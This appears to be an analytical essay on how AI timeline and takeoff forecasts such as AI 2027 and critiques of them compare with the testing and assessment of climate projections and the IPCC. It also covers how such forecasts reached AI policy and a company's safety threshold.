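An emissions pathway is an input to a tested climate model, so researchers can replace the pathway and keep the model. *AI 2027* combines inputs such as compute growth, a mechanism (AI speeding up AI research) and an outcome (superintelligence) in one story. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, the missed date alone will not show whether companies bought too few chips, coding was harder to automate than expected, or the feedback from AI research was weaker than the story requires.

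The supplements to *AI 2027* separate some of these parts into individual forecasts for compute, timelines, takeoff, security and the AI's goals, so a critic can reject one and keep the others. But the timeline and takeoff forecasts did not generate the story. Lifland said they influenced the order and spacing of some milestones but mainly served to explain the team's reasoning. By contrast, a climate modeller who changes the emissions has to run the model again and report whatever temperature it produces.

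Reading *AI 2027* as a forecast was less of a mistake than reading RCP8.5 as one, because *AI 2027* was meant to describe a likely course of events, while RCP8.5 was meant as a worst case. Readers' main mistake about *AI 2027* was thinking that its team was confident about the year.

Climate researchers also publish several scenarios together. CMIP7 has seven, so anyone who finds the high one far-fetched can use another. *AI 2027* has two endings, but they follow the same path until the committee votes, so neither covers the possibility that coding isn't automated until 2035.

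Publishing probabilities may not be enough to prevent either misreading. RCP8.5 was published without a probability, and many users assumed it was the most likely path. The AI Futures Project publishes probabilities, but reporters still confused the most likely year with the median.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made its forecasts conditional on the fastest technically feasible progress, because it thought this was more informative than guessing how much governments would slow AI down.

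These AI forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down, much as the old emissions baselines assumed no climate policy. Climate researchers have just dropped those baselines, and the CMIP7 scenarios instead start from current policies and make them weaker or stronger. The history of RCP8.5 suggests that headlines could easily report an AI forecast's date without its condition. A second date, assuming that current policies continue, would make the condition harder to overlook.

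The condition also needs a more exact definition. A fall in investment could delay AI without any government acting, and anyone scoring the forecast would need to know whether that counts as a slowdown.

The AI Futures Project's nearest equivalent to a scenario with strong climate policy is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it released in July 2026 as "the least bad plan we currently know of". Because of its work on the plan, the project added simulated training runs to its takeoff model. It can now estimate how a policy that limits compute would slow progress by running the model with and without the limit. This is closer to how climate researchers use scenarios, but no country has yet imposed such a limit, so there are no observations of its effect to support the estimate.

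Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts of this kind. They point out that an official who is given a 20% chance of some event learns little about whether a particular policy would change it.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

People who read a forecast may act on it and change the outcome. Climate warnings, for example, can reduce emissions. Suppose governments respond to a projection of 4.6°C of warming by subsidising solar power, and the world then warms by only 3°C. That would not make the projection wrong, because it assumed higher emissions than occurred.

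It is hard to determine how much warnings have reduced emissions. Hausfather and colleagues say that even the effect of the 2015 Paris Agreement is difficult to isolate, since clean energy would probably have become cheaper without it. But they also say that policy and investment helped make solar power cheap. American government research helped develop the technology in the 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies expanded the market, and Chinese investment later cut costs dramatically.

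AI forecasts may instead speed up what they describe. Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Forecasts can also prompt regulation, which could slow development.

Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The American semiconductor industry adopted it as a baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies, investors and governments planned research around it. Gordon Moore, who first described the trend, later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep pace. Shared expectations like this help people coordinate, but they also make the forecast's record harder to interpret. Moore's law stayed accurate partly because people believed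 it, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that the technology would have improved at that rate anyway.

Forecasts of AI spending have the same problem. Suppose spending would have grown 2.5-fold a year, but investors read that AGI is near and spending grows threefold a year instead. After three years, it is 73% higher than it would have been, or about seven months ahead. A forecast that assumed threefold growth would then look accurate partly because investors believed it.

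*AI 2027* denies in a footnote, quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, that it is trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and adds that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". But the scenario's effect also depends on how readers respond. It might persuade an official to regulate AI and an investor to put more money into it, and it is not clear which response has been stronger.

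Beliefs about climate change can alter emissions but not how much infrared radiation CO2 absorbs. In AI, investment and research staff help drive software progress, and a forecast can attract more of both. Anyone correcting an old forecast would therefore have to work out how much of each it had attracted.

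## Criticism of takeoff models and contrarian attacks on climate models

Critics of AI timeline and takeoff models say they are too weak to guide decisions. Climate contrarians, who reject the mainstream view of how serious global warming is, have said the same about climate models for more than thirty years. But the arguments differ in quality. A famous attack on Hansen's 1988 projections compared the real climate with a scenario that never happened. The most detailed critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model found faults that its makers partly admitted. The arguments have to be judged on their content, because a critic's motives or funding do not show whether an argument is sound.

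### The two missing curves

In July 1998 the climatologist Patrick Michaels told the US House of Representatives that Hansen's model had predicted 0.45°C of warming between 1988 and 1997, while ground-based thermometers showed 0.11°C. In the testimony, published by the Cato Institute (1998), he called the forecast "an astounding failure". The excess of 0.34°C is about three times the observed warming, and critics later repeated that Hansen had been wrong by 300%.

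The 0.45°C came from scenario A, the highest of Hansen's three scenarios. Gavin Schmidt reports that Michaels had erased the two lower curves from the graph. Hansen replied in *Michael Crichton’s “Scientific Method”* that every map of future temperature shown to Congress in 1988 came from scenario B, which his group had thought most plausible.

Michaels had a defence for using scenario A, since Hansen had called it "business as usual" before Congress. Climate Audit's *Hansen 1988* (2008) also quotes Hansen's guess that the world was heading somewhere between A and B. A critic could fairly have shown both curves and said that Hansen expected too much growth in emissions. But that would have been a criticism of the emissions forecast, and Michaels used the comparison to dismiss the climate models. In the same testimony, Michaels argued that CO2 and methane were rising more slowly than expected,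 which was a good reason to compare the temperature record with a lower scenario.

Skeptical Science's *Patrick Michaels Continues to Distort Hansen 1988, Part 1* attributes three-quarters of the difference in forcing between scenarios A and B over that decade to CFCs, which governments had begun to phase out. It finds that forcing from greenhouse gases actually grew slightly less than even in scenario C. Once Hausfather and colleagues corrected for forcing, scenario A was consistent with observations up to 2017.

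Michaels's comparison also covered only nine years. McKitrick and Christy (2018), in *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later*, object to comparisons that end in 2017, because the real El Niños and volcanic eruptions did not match those in the scenarios. That objection applies more strongly to a nine-year comparison than to one of nearly thirty years.

Unlike many critics, Michaels offered a rival forecast. Michaels testified that the world had already warmed by 0.5°C and would warm by about another 1.0°C by 2100, for a total of roughly 1.5°C. Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and should pass 1.5°C around 2030, about seventy years ahead of that forecast. Hansen's scenario B has been much more accurate, although Hansen concedes that its close match with temperatures up to 2005 was partly luck, because the model was too sensitive.

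### What Christy got right about the tropical atmosphere

John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville makes a stronger argument. Models have long projected that the tropical upper troposphere will warm more than the surface, because rising moist air releases its heat high up. Christy and Roy Spencer, who compile a satellite temperature record, reported in 1990 that the air above the surface had not warmed over the previous decade. According to Mitchell (2020), the finding was a great surprise.

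Spencer's *New Santer et al. Paper on Satellites vs. Models* reproduces February 2016 testimony to Congress in which Christy said that climate models showed the bulk of the atmosphere warming about 2.5 times too much. The Niskanen Center quotes Christy's conclusion that the models would be "of highly questionable value in determining policy".

Schmidt (2016), in *Comparing models to the satellite datasets*, accepts Christy's calculation of the model temperatures but objects to how Christy drew the graphs. Christy aligned the curves in an unusual way, which raised the models by 0.14°C in 2015 compared with a ten-year baseline. He smoothed models and observations differently at the end of the record. He showed too little of the spread among model runs and none of the uncertainty in the satellite data.

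The uncertainty in the satellite records matters most. From 1979 to 2015, the middle troposphere warmed by 0.210°C per decade in the average model, 0.129°C in one satellite record and 0.072°C in Christy's own. The modeled rate was therefore 1.6 times the rate in the first record and 2.9 times the rate in Christy's. Better graphs shrink the gap between models and observations, as Schmidt says, but do not remove it.

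In 2016, Schmidt thought the most likely causes were errors in the models' forcing and the timing of El Niños, and he saw no reason yet to blame climate sensitivity. McKitrick and Christy later examined 38 newer models in *Pervasive Warming Bias in CMIP6 Tropospheric Layers* and found that the excess warming now appeared globally as well as in the tropics. The IPCC's *Human Influence on the Climate System* notes that these models generally still warmed more than observations despite using updated forcing. It concludes, with medium confidence, that models overestimated warming in the upper tropical troposphere by at least 0.1°C per decade from 1979 to 2014.

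Part of the error comes from the sea surface, where models simulate too much warming in the tropics. When modellers use observed sea surface temperatures instead, the gap between simulated and observed warming higher in the atmosphere shrinks. The IPCC adds that some studies, including one by McKitrick and Christy, suggest that excessive climate sensitivity in the models also contributes.

Christy has therefore identified a real error, and the IPCC cites the work. The policy conclusion does not follow from that error, because choosing between emissions paths depends mostly on global surface temperature, which models have projected much better.

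### The Energy Department's report

In July 2025 the US Energy Department published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reports that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had picked its five authors, who questioned how severe global warming is. Christy and McKitrick were among them.

A group of climate scientists published a 450-page response. One of them, Andrew Dessler, summarises its findings in a post reissued as Dessler (2026), in *The Fix is Still In*. The scientists found that the report quoted research selectively, left out contrary results and made simple errors. Readers can check each of these charges against the cited papers. Dessler also calls the report fossil-fuel propaganda, which is a claim about motive and adds nothing to the scientific case.

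The dispute was still open on 12 November 2026, when Dessler wrote that one of the report's authors had mentioned a revised version that answers the criticism. Dessler wants the authors to reply to every point and an independent editor to judge the replies, as journals and the IPCC require. Otherwise the authors can ignore any objection they dislike.

The courts have dealt with how the Energy Department set up the group, not with the group's science. Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled on 30 January that the law on federal advisory committees applied to the group and that the department had violated it. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the judge dismissed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from the case after finding no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the department had broken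 that law.

In February the EPA withdrew its formal finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes a court motion by opponents of the withdrawal. They say the EPA relied on a draft of the report in its proposal to argue that limits on vehicle emissions would be futile, but disclaimed it in the final rule and used a new analysis. The case was still pending in August.

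### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 has had nothing like this amount of testing. It forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, starting from 15 minutes. In about 40% of the simulations, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time needed for n doublings is

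t = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and t approaches 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. Solving for n gives the horizon H at time t, where H₀ is the starting horizon:

H = H₀ × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

At 45 months the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. H₀ only multiplies the result, so that date is the same regardless of what the AI can do today.

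The computational physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* in June 2025. Its central complaint is that AI 2027's curve would still produce a superhuman coder before the end of 2029 even if the AI started with a time horizon of a nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years.

A Reddit user had tried something similar on the full model by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because many of the other simulations used a constant doubling time. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, or more than 13 years at 4.5 months each. On the accelerating curve, the same change delays the date by 15 months at most.

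titotal does not think the infinity alone makes the curve wrong, since it could be a good approximation over a short period. The makers also stopped using the curve once the horizon reached a threshold. What titotal wanted was a reason to choose this curve over others, and the evidence was thin. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

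The makers had mentioned the argument that an AI better than any human should have an infinite horizon, but said it was unclear whether that would ever happen. They now use this argument as a reason to prefer an accelerating curve. It may be a good reason to expect very long horizons eventually, but it does not determine whether they arrive in 45 months or 45 years.

titotal found other problems by running the model's parts in ways its makers had not:

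- The model assumed that AI was already speeding up research. Run backwards, its formula implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated a speed-up of only 3–30%.
- The makers fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, to estimate when AI would match the best human. The simulation did not use the result. It used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.
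- A graph that two of the *AI 2027* authors had shared as matching the forecast did not come from the model.

titotal first called the RE-Bench description a falsehood, then apologised after finding the chosen dates in a table, but still thought the write-up misleading.

### Changing one input at a time

A perturbation test changes one input to a model and records how far the output moves. The table does this for the horizon curve alone, leaving out any speed-up from AI doing research. One of the two forecasters set the threshold for a superhuman coder at a horizon of a month and a half, about 250 working hours, and the other, Lifland, set it at ten years, about 20,000 hours.

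| Change to the curve | Months to reach 250 hours | Months to reach 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 37 |
| Start at 1 hour instead of 15 minutes | 26 | 35 |
| Start at 15 nanoseconds | 44.6 | 44.8 |
| Each doubling 5% shorter instead of 10% | 36 | 51 |
| Each doubling 15% shorter | 24 | 28 |
| All doublings equally long | 45 | 73 |

Making the AI four times as capable at the start moves the predicted date two to four months earlier. Removing the acceleration delays it by 16 months for the lower threshold and three years for the higher one. Yet the original model fixed the rate of acceleration at 10%, with no uncertainty range or explanation.

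Another critic, who had edited the model's code, argued to Lifland that its makers should have run and published such tests. In this critic's analysis, the headline date depended almost entirely on two accelerating terms, the shrinking doubling time and the speed-up from AI doing research. The critic also suspected double counting, because recent fast progress on METR's tasks could be evidence for either term, but the model used both.

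The critic then compared the AI timeline model to a hypothetical climate model in which the effect of carbon at least doubled in 2028, and perhaps became infinite, because the researchers thought something similar might be happening on Jupiter. In the analogy, Jupiter stood for human beings. The timeline model's makers had argued that people find it easier to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks, and the critic saw little reason to expect the same of language models.

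Lifland replied that climate is easier to model with solid data, and that the two accelerating terms describe separate processes. He agreed that more tests and a better structure would be ideal, but said they would have taken much longer, and he thought the broad conclusion would have been the same. The critic disagreed, because anyone who had seen how much the result depended on two assumptions would have put them at the front.

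The Jupiter comparison is too harsh, since METR's data did show a recent acceleration, though a short one. But the critic was right that readers needed to know which parameters mattered. *AI 2027* presented a forecast with many parameters, and readers could easily have thought that all of them mattered. In the simple energy balance for the climate, by contrast, halving the forcing halves the final warming, so it is easy to see which input matters.

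### What the makers conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They had argued that the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it supported acceleration, but withdrew this argument after titotal showed that the shrinking delay was, if anything, evidence against it. They agreed to correct the graph and to say clearly that even their "exponential" simulations accelerated once AI began to help with research. They also accepted that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model.

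An updated version was already under way before titotal's critique appeared, so the critique did not prompt all of the changes. The update added a range of uncertainty to the 10% figure and moved the two methods' medians to 2029 and 2030, but it still gave a roughly 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder arriving by the end of 2027. Without any built-in acceleration of the horizon, Lifland put the chance at more than 10%. Readers could therefore reject the disputed curve and still consider 2027 a serious possibility, provided they accepted the rest of the model.

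The model's makers rejected the demand for more validation before publishing. They said it was not feasible for a model that included every important factor, called theirs the "least bad" one available, and challenged others to do better. An explicit model does have one clear advantage over a bare opinion, which is that others can test it. The Reddit user could run the 15-nanosecond test only because the code was public. But titotal mainly objected to people making life decisions based on the model, and public code does not answer that objection.

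Another defence was that the team already expected fast progress and used the model to check that their story was consistent with existing trends. Critics answered that someone who can choose both the curve and its parameters can make almost any story pass this check. titotal illustrated this with six curves that all arguably fitted the data but gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from within a year to never.

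The model that replaced this one in December 2025 was still very sensitive to the rate of acceleration, but readers could change that parameter themselves in the published version.

### Capable AI and slow institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI will change society gradually, over decades. People have to turn a new method into useful products, and organisations then have to change how they work. In areas such as medicine, safety rules slow this down further, often for good reason.

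One reply is that a takeoff could begin before most of society has adopted AI. AI research takes place inside a few companies whose staff are eager to use the newest tools, and these companies could automate their own programming without waiting for hospitals to reorganise. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic supports this reply, since the wider economy had changed far less.

The objection is stronger against the events that *AI 2027* describes after coding is automated. In one ending, robots build more robots on a huge scale by 2030, which would require factories, mines and power supplies to expand extremely fast. Better software does not remove the delays in building this infrastructure. A forecaster can therefore expect automated coding soon and still expect social change to take much longer.

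### Four questions for a critic

The same four questions can be put to a critic in either field:

1. Does the objection address what the model assumes, calculates or leaves out?
2. If someone repeats the comparison with the right inputs, does the fault remain?
3. Does the critic say what will happen instead?
4. Has that rival forecast done better so far?

| Objection | Addresses the content | Survives a rerun | Rival forecast | Rival's record |
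|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaels: Hansen's forecast failed | Only one scenario of three | No | About 1°C more by 2100 | Much worse than Hansen's |
| Christy: models run hot | Yes | Yes, with a smaller gap | Less warming than models project | Better in the upper tropical air, not for surface warming overall |
| titotal: the horizon curve is arbitrary | Yes | Yes | None | None to score |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: society changes slowly | Yes, for effects outside AI companies | No run to repeat | Gradual change over decades | Too early to score |
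| "The forecasters moved their date" | No | Nothing to rerun | None | None to score |

The Energy Department's report has no row because it makes many separate claims, and each would need its own answers.

A critic does not need a rival forecast to show that a model contains a bug or that one arbitrary number controls its output. titotal declined to offer one, saying it would be just as shaky, and recommended plans that allow for great uncertainty. That position is consistent. The modelers' challenge to do better is fairer when a critic also makes claims about the future. For example, titotal was confident that a software-only takeoff would not work, but the critique gives no argument for this claim, so it deserves no more trust than the modelers' guesses.

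The last row of the table is a common but weak dismissal, because a revised date does not show what was wrong with the model. Calling *AI 2027* science fiction is also weak because the label does not identify a wrong assumption. Even showing that a model is bad does not show that progress will be slow. Michaels made a similar mistake when he concluded that warming was not dangerous because a model seemed to have projected too much of it.

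Progress has also been faster than some sceptics expected. In 2025 the cautious choice was METR's long-run doubling time of seven months. titotal agreed with METR's decision to fit only a simple exponential to so few points, and warned that the recent faster pace might be temporary. On the seven-month trend, a superhuman coder would arrive in 2031 or 2035, depending on the threshold. By November 2026 the horizon at 50% success was doubling about every 3.6 months. One of titotal's six curves continued the faster pace of 2024–25 and put the superhuman coder in mid-2027 or mid-2029. That curve now looks much closer to the observed trend than the seven-month line does.

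The faster pace does not confirm the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, because a steady doubling time of about four months would have produced similar results so far. The two curves will soon diverge. With the model's central values and a start date of April 2025, the accelerating curve reaches infinity in January 2029, and any finite horizon measured after that will contradict it.

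## Model results in policy, with and without an assessment body

Most officials rely on the IPCC rather than looking at climate model output themselves. Its authors assess the published research, and its member governments approve a summary. AI timeline and takeoff models have no comparable process, so an official who uses one usually gets the forecast directly from the people who made it.

### From a climate model run to a law

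The IPCC does no research of its own and runs no climate models. For its 2021 estimate of climate sensitivity, modelling groups ran the CMIP6 experiments and published the output. Other researchers analysed it alongside evidence from past climates and published their findings in journals. Teams of IPCC authors then assessed those papers together.

According to the Climate Service Center's *IPCC AR6 made easy*, the physical science part of the sixth report had 234 authors from 66 countries, who assessed more than 14,000 studies. Experts reviewed the first draft, and experts and governments reviewed the second. Reviewers sent 78,007 comments, and review editors check that the authors have dealt with them.

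The authors attach standard terms to their main findings. A level of confidence, from very low to very high, reflects how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. Terms such as "likely" stand for probabilities. The two scales measure different things. For example, someone can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The authors had high confidence that climate sensitivity was likely between 2.5°C and 4°C.

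Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the authors. Any government can object to a sentence, but the authors can refuse a change that the underlying chapters do not support. The IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report Fact Sheet* (2021) lists this meeting for 26 July to 6 August 2021 and publication for 9 August.

Britain's net-zero target shows how such a report can change a law. In October 2018 the IPCC reported that emission paths keeping warming to about 1.5°C reach net-zero CO2 around 2050. A week later the British government asked its climate advisers to review the national target, which was then an 80% cut by 2050. Parliament raised it to net zero in June 2019. The 1.5°C goal was a political choice governments made in Paris in 2015, and the models helped show what it required.

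In 2009, the EPA relied partly on IPCC assessments when it found that greenhouse gases endanger the public. That finding gave it a basis for limiting vehicle emissions. The agency withdrew the finding in February 2026, which shows that an assessment does not bind later governments.

### Slow, cautious and open to pressure

The IPCC process takes years. Its 2021 physical science report appeared eight years after the previous one. The IPCC (2024) explains that each working group sets a date by which journals must have accepted a paper for its authors to use it. For the 2021 report, the date was 31 January, about six months before publication. Carbon Brief's *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC's climate science report* found that 2% of the references dated from January 2021, as researchers hurried to meet the deadline.

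An AI assessment with the same six-month gap would be badly out of date when it appeared, because at the recent pace the time horizon METR measures more than triples in six months.

The workload is also growing. The *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023) says that the climate literature grew by more than 500% between the fourth and sixth reports, and the number of review comments by more than 260%, while author teams grew far less. Most authors wanted the next report to wait for new model experiments, but many wanted it sooner to make it more useful to governments.

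Critics also call the IPCC too cautious. Its 2007 report projected 18–59 cm of sea-level rise by the 2090s but left out future rapid changes in the flow of ice, because the published research could not support an estimate. The report disclosed this omission, but anyone who took only the range from it would have missed one of the most serious risks.

Line-by-line approval lets governments remove things they dislike. In 2014 they cut several charts from the summary of the report on reducing emissions. The charts grouped countries' emissions by income, and some governments feared that the groupings would hurt them in treaty negotiations. The charts stayed in the full report, so the pressure affected what busy officials were likely to see more than it affected the scientists' findings. Approving a summary also makes it harder for a government to dismiss the findings later.

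### Who has used AI forecasts

*AI 2027* reached a senior official much faster. Seven weeks after it was published, US Vice President JD Vance discussed AI with the columnist Ross Douthat in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Press reports said Vance had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI that seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Nothing in his answer connects the scenario to a decision.

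Open Philanthropy had a closer connection to the models, since Cotra and Davidson both wrote theirs while working there. It wanted to know how urgently to spend money on AI risk, but it had already made AI risk a priority in 2016. That year its then head, Holden Karnofsky, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. In 2021, with Cotra's model to draw on, he put the chance by 2036 at more than 10%. The two estimates were nearly the same, so the model supported an existing priority. It may have changed how much Open Philanthropy spent, but that is harder to establish.

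In 2026, two international reports written for governments used AI forecasts, though they relied mostly on measured trends and expert surveys. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's time horizon trend to 2030. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, wrote that if the trend continued, AI agents would soon complete programming tasks that take people days or weeks. Neither report recommends a policy, so neither is evidence that a forecast changed policy.

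### The forecast that triggered a company's rule

At Anthropic, a forecast did trigger a rule. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's position changed within days. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a stock market listing document dated 2 November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", not on what it had observed from current models.

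A day before the second filing, Anthropic reported in a safety document that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other where the company expects its research to go.

A rule that also responds to forecasts can take effect earlier than one that waits for measurements. Suppose the pace of progress rises from 1.5 times to twice its old level over six months, and evaluators need three months to confirm the rise. If growth continues at the same rate, the pace will be about 2.3 times the old level by the time they report. A company that acts on a sound forecast avoids this delay.

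Outsiders cannot tell whether the forecast is sound. METR's assessment, published five days earlier, does not settle this for them because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that developers define such thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. Anthropic both made this forecast and decided that it met the rule. Anthropic had some incentive to find otherwise, since the finding brings obligations and appeared in a document for investors. That makes the decision more credible, but it does not replace a check of the reasoning.

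The consequences are also limited. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Reaching the automated research threshold triggers one of the commitments Anthropic will keep regardless of its competitors. The industry recommendations are more demanding. At certain thresholds, they call for a "strong argument" from developers that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will strive to advance them but does not commit to them unconditionally.

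### What the two international bodies assess

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The panel gives technical feedback but, unlike IPCC delegates, does not approve the text. The writers include Davidson and Sayash Kapoor, who disagree about how quickly AI will transform society. Lifland was an informal reviewer.

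On timelines, Bengio and colleagues say that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will appear. They present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), call all four plausible, and give no probabilities:

| Progress after 2025 | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Does many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
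| Slows | A useful assistant with limited ability to learn | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Continues | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law |
| Accelerates | Matches or beats people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Events have already overtaken the first scenario, in which progress stops after 2025, because METR's time horizon rose several-fold during 2026.

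Bengio and colleagues also cite a pilot study in which forecasters estimated how likely AI was to make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%. The estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI beats human researchers on month-long projects. The report lists the feedback from AI research as a major gap in the evidence, but it does not run a takeoff model, compare the equations of different models or test how their dates change with their inputs.

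One of its calculations contains a mismatch that an outside team would have noticed by redoing the arithmetic. The report puts growth in software efficiency at two- to sixfold a year. It then says that at the top of current estimates, developers could reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But sixfold annual growth compounds to a factor of about 7,800 over five years, or about 1,300 over four. A factor of 10 to 100 over five years requires growth of only 1.6- to 2.5-fold a year.

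The report also became outdated quickly. It cites a forecast in which experts gave AI a 50% chance of scoring 55% on FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. By July 2026, the UN panel was reporting a best score of 88%. The two figures may cover slightly different sets of problems, but the forecast was clearly much too low.

The UN General Assembly established the panel in August 2025. Minkara of the United Nations Information Center in Washington says it has 40 members with three-year terms and will report every year. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States, where most leading AI developers are based, thus opposed the body that most resembles an IPCC for AI. If the panel needed every government to approve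 its summary, as the IPCC does, US opposition could block the summary.

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI charts two trends. METR's time horizon had been doubling every 6.6 months but has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by 15.3 points a year since April 2024, up from 8.1. The panel also describes short-, medium- and long-term developments but gives no dates for them. It places self-improving AI and an "exponential acceleration of the technology" in the long term. It does not assess any timeline model. Its examples of gaps in the evidence include productivity, jobs and the environment, but not how far AI can speed up its own development.

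The panel's first full report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026). It can also publish shorter briefs between annual reports, and one of these briefs could compare timeline and takeoff models. But until other researchers have compared and reproduced the models, the panel or any other assessment body could only summarise what the modellers say about their own work.

### Acting before the models have been tested

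The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI but may get it too late to act. At the launch of the panel's report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026). Bengio and colleagues write that acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, and that waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

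The history of climate policy offers some support for acting early. More than 150 countries signed the United Nations climate convention in June 1992. Only four years of temperatures were then available to test Hansen's 1988 projections, and two to test those in the IPCC's first report. The convention says that when there is a threat of serious damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Most of the projections later proved fairly accurate, so waiting until researchers could score them would have delayed action by decades.

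The comparison with AI is limited because the physics behind the climate projections was already well established in 1992, whereas nobody has comparable grounds for saying that research by AI will keep accelerating, as a fast takeoff requires. It is also limited because direct evidence that AI is becoming more capable is enough to justify many policies.

The convention also required little at first. Countries agreed to report their emissions and meet regularly, and richer ones accepted a non-binding aim of returning to 1990 levels by 2000. Binding cuts for richer countries came only with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The precedent therefore supports cheap measures that governments can strengthen later much more than it supports expensive restrictions based on an untested model.

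### RAND's advice on scenarios and triggers

Sarma and colleagues at RAND want governments to plan for a fast arrival of AGI the way military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Such planners choose contingencies that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues put little trust in any specific forecast date, but they do put weight on the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. That shift is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the models behind many of the forecasts are closely related.

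They also recommend setting triggers that would make officials reconsider their plans, such as AI that can complete several-week software projects on its own or AI that automates more than half of AI research. The first trigger may be met soon. At the recent pace, METR's 50% time horizon would reach four working weeks around June 2027, although a 50% success rate on well-specified tasks falls well short of dependable work on a real project.

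Sarma and colleagues advise against making the policy response to a milestone automatic. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Anthropic's rule goes further by tying a commitment to the threshold in advance. That makes the rule harder to ignore, but the company still had to judge whether it had met the threshold.

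The timing of a response should also depend on the policy. For security, Sarma and colleagues propose that governments respond to what AI can do in tests, before companies release it. Governments should continue to support research and training regardless of forecasts. They can wait for signs of displacement before helping displaced workers, but they need to set up the programmes in advance because legislation and administration take years.

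Sarma and colleagues argue for independent validation because these models already influence expectations and investment. They want outside teams to reproduce Biological Anchors and similar models, build rivals with different structures, and search for conditions under which the forecasts fail. A shared record of every model's assumptions would show where the dates diverge. The validators should be independent of the companies whose future they are forecasting, and should work in several institutions so that the effort does not depend on one funder or government. Sarma and colleagues also propose forecasting contests on milestones 6 to 24 months away, which can be scored soon enough to be useful. They concede that if AGI arrives within the next few years, much of this work will come too late.

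### The cost of a wrong date for two decisions

Suppose a government has to prepare for a dangerous AI capability that will arrive in either three or eight years. It is considering two measures. One is a unit of specialists to test advanced AI systems, which would take three years to recruit and train. The other is a legal limit, starting in three years, on the compute that companies may use for AI research.

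If the government builds the unit for the earlier date and the later one turns out to be right, it pays for five extra years. The specialists can still test existing systems and advise on other policies during that time, so some of the money is well spent. If the government plans for the later date and the capability arrives early, it has nobody qualified to judge the danger and cannot train specialists quickly.

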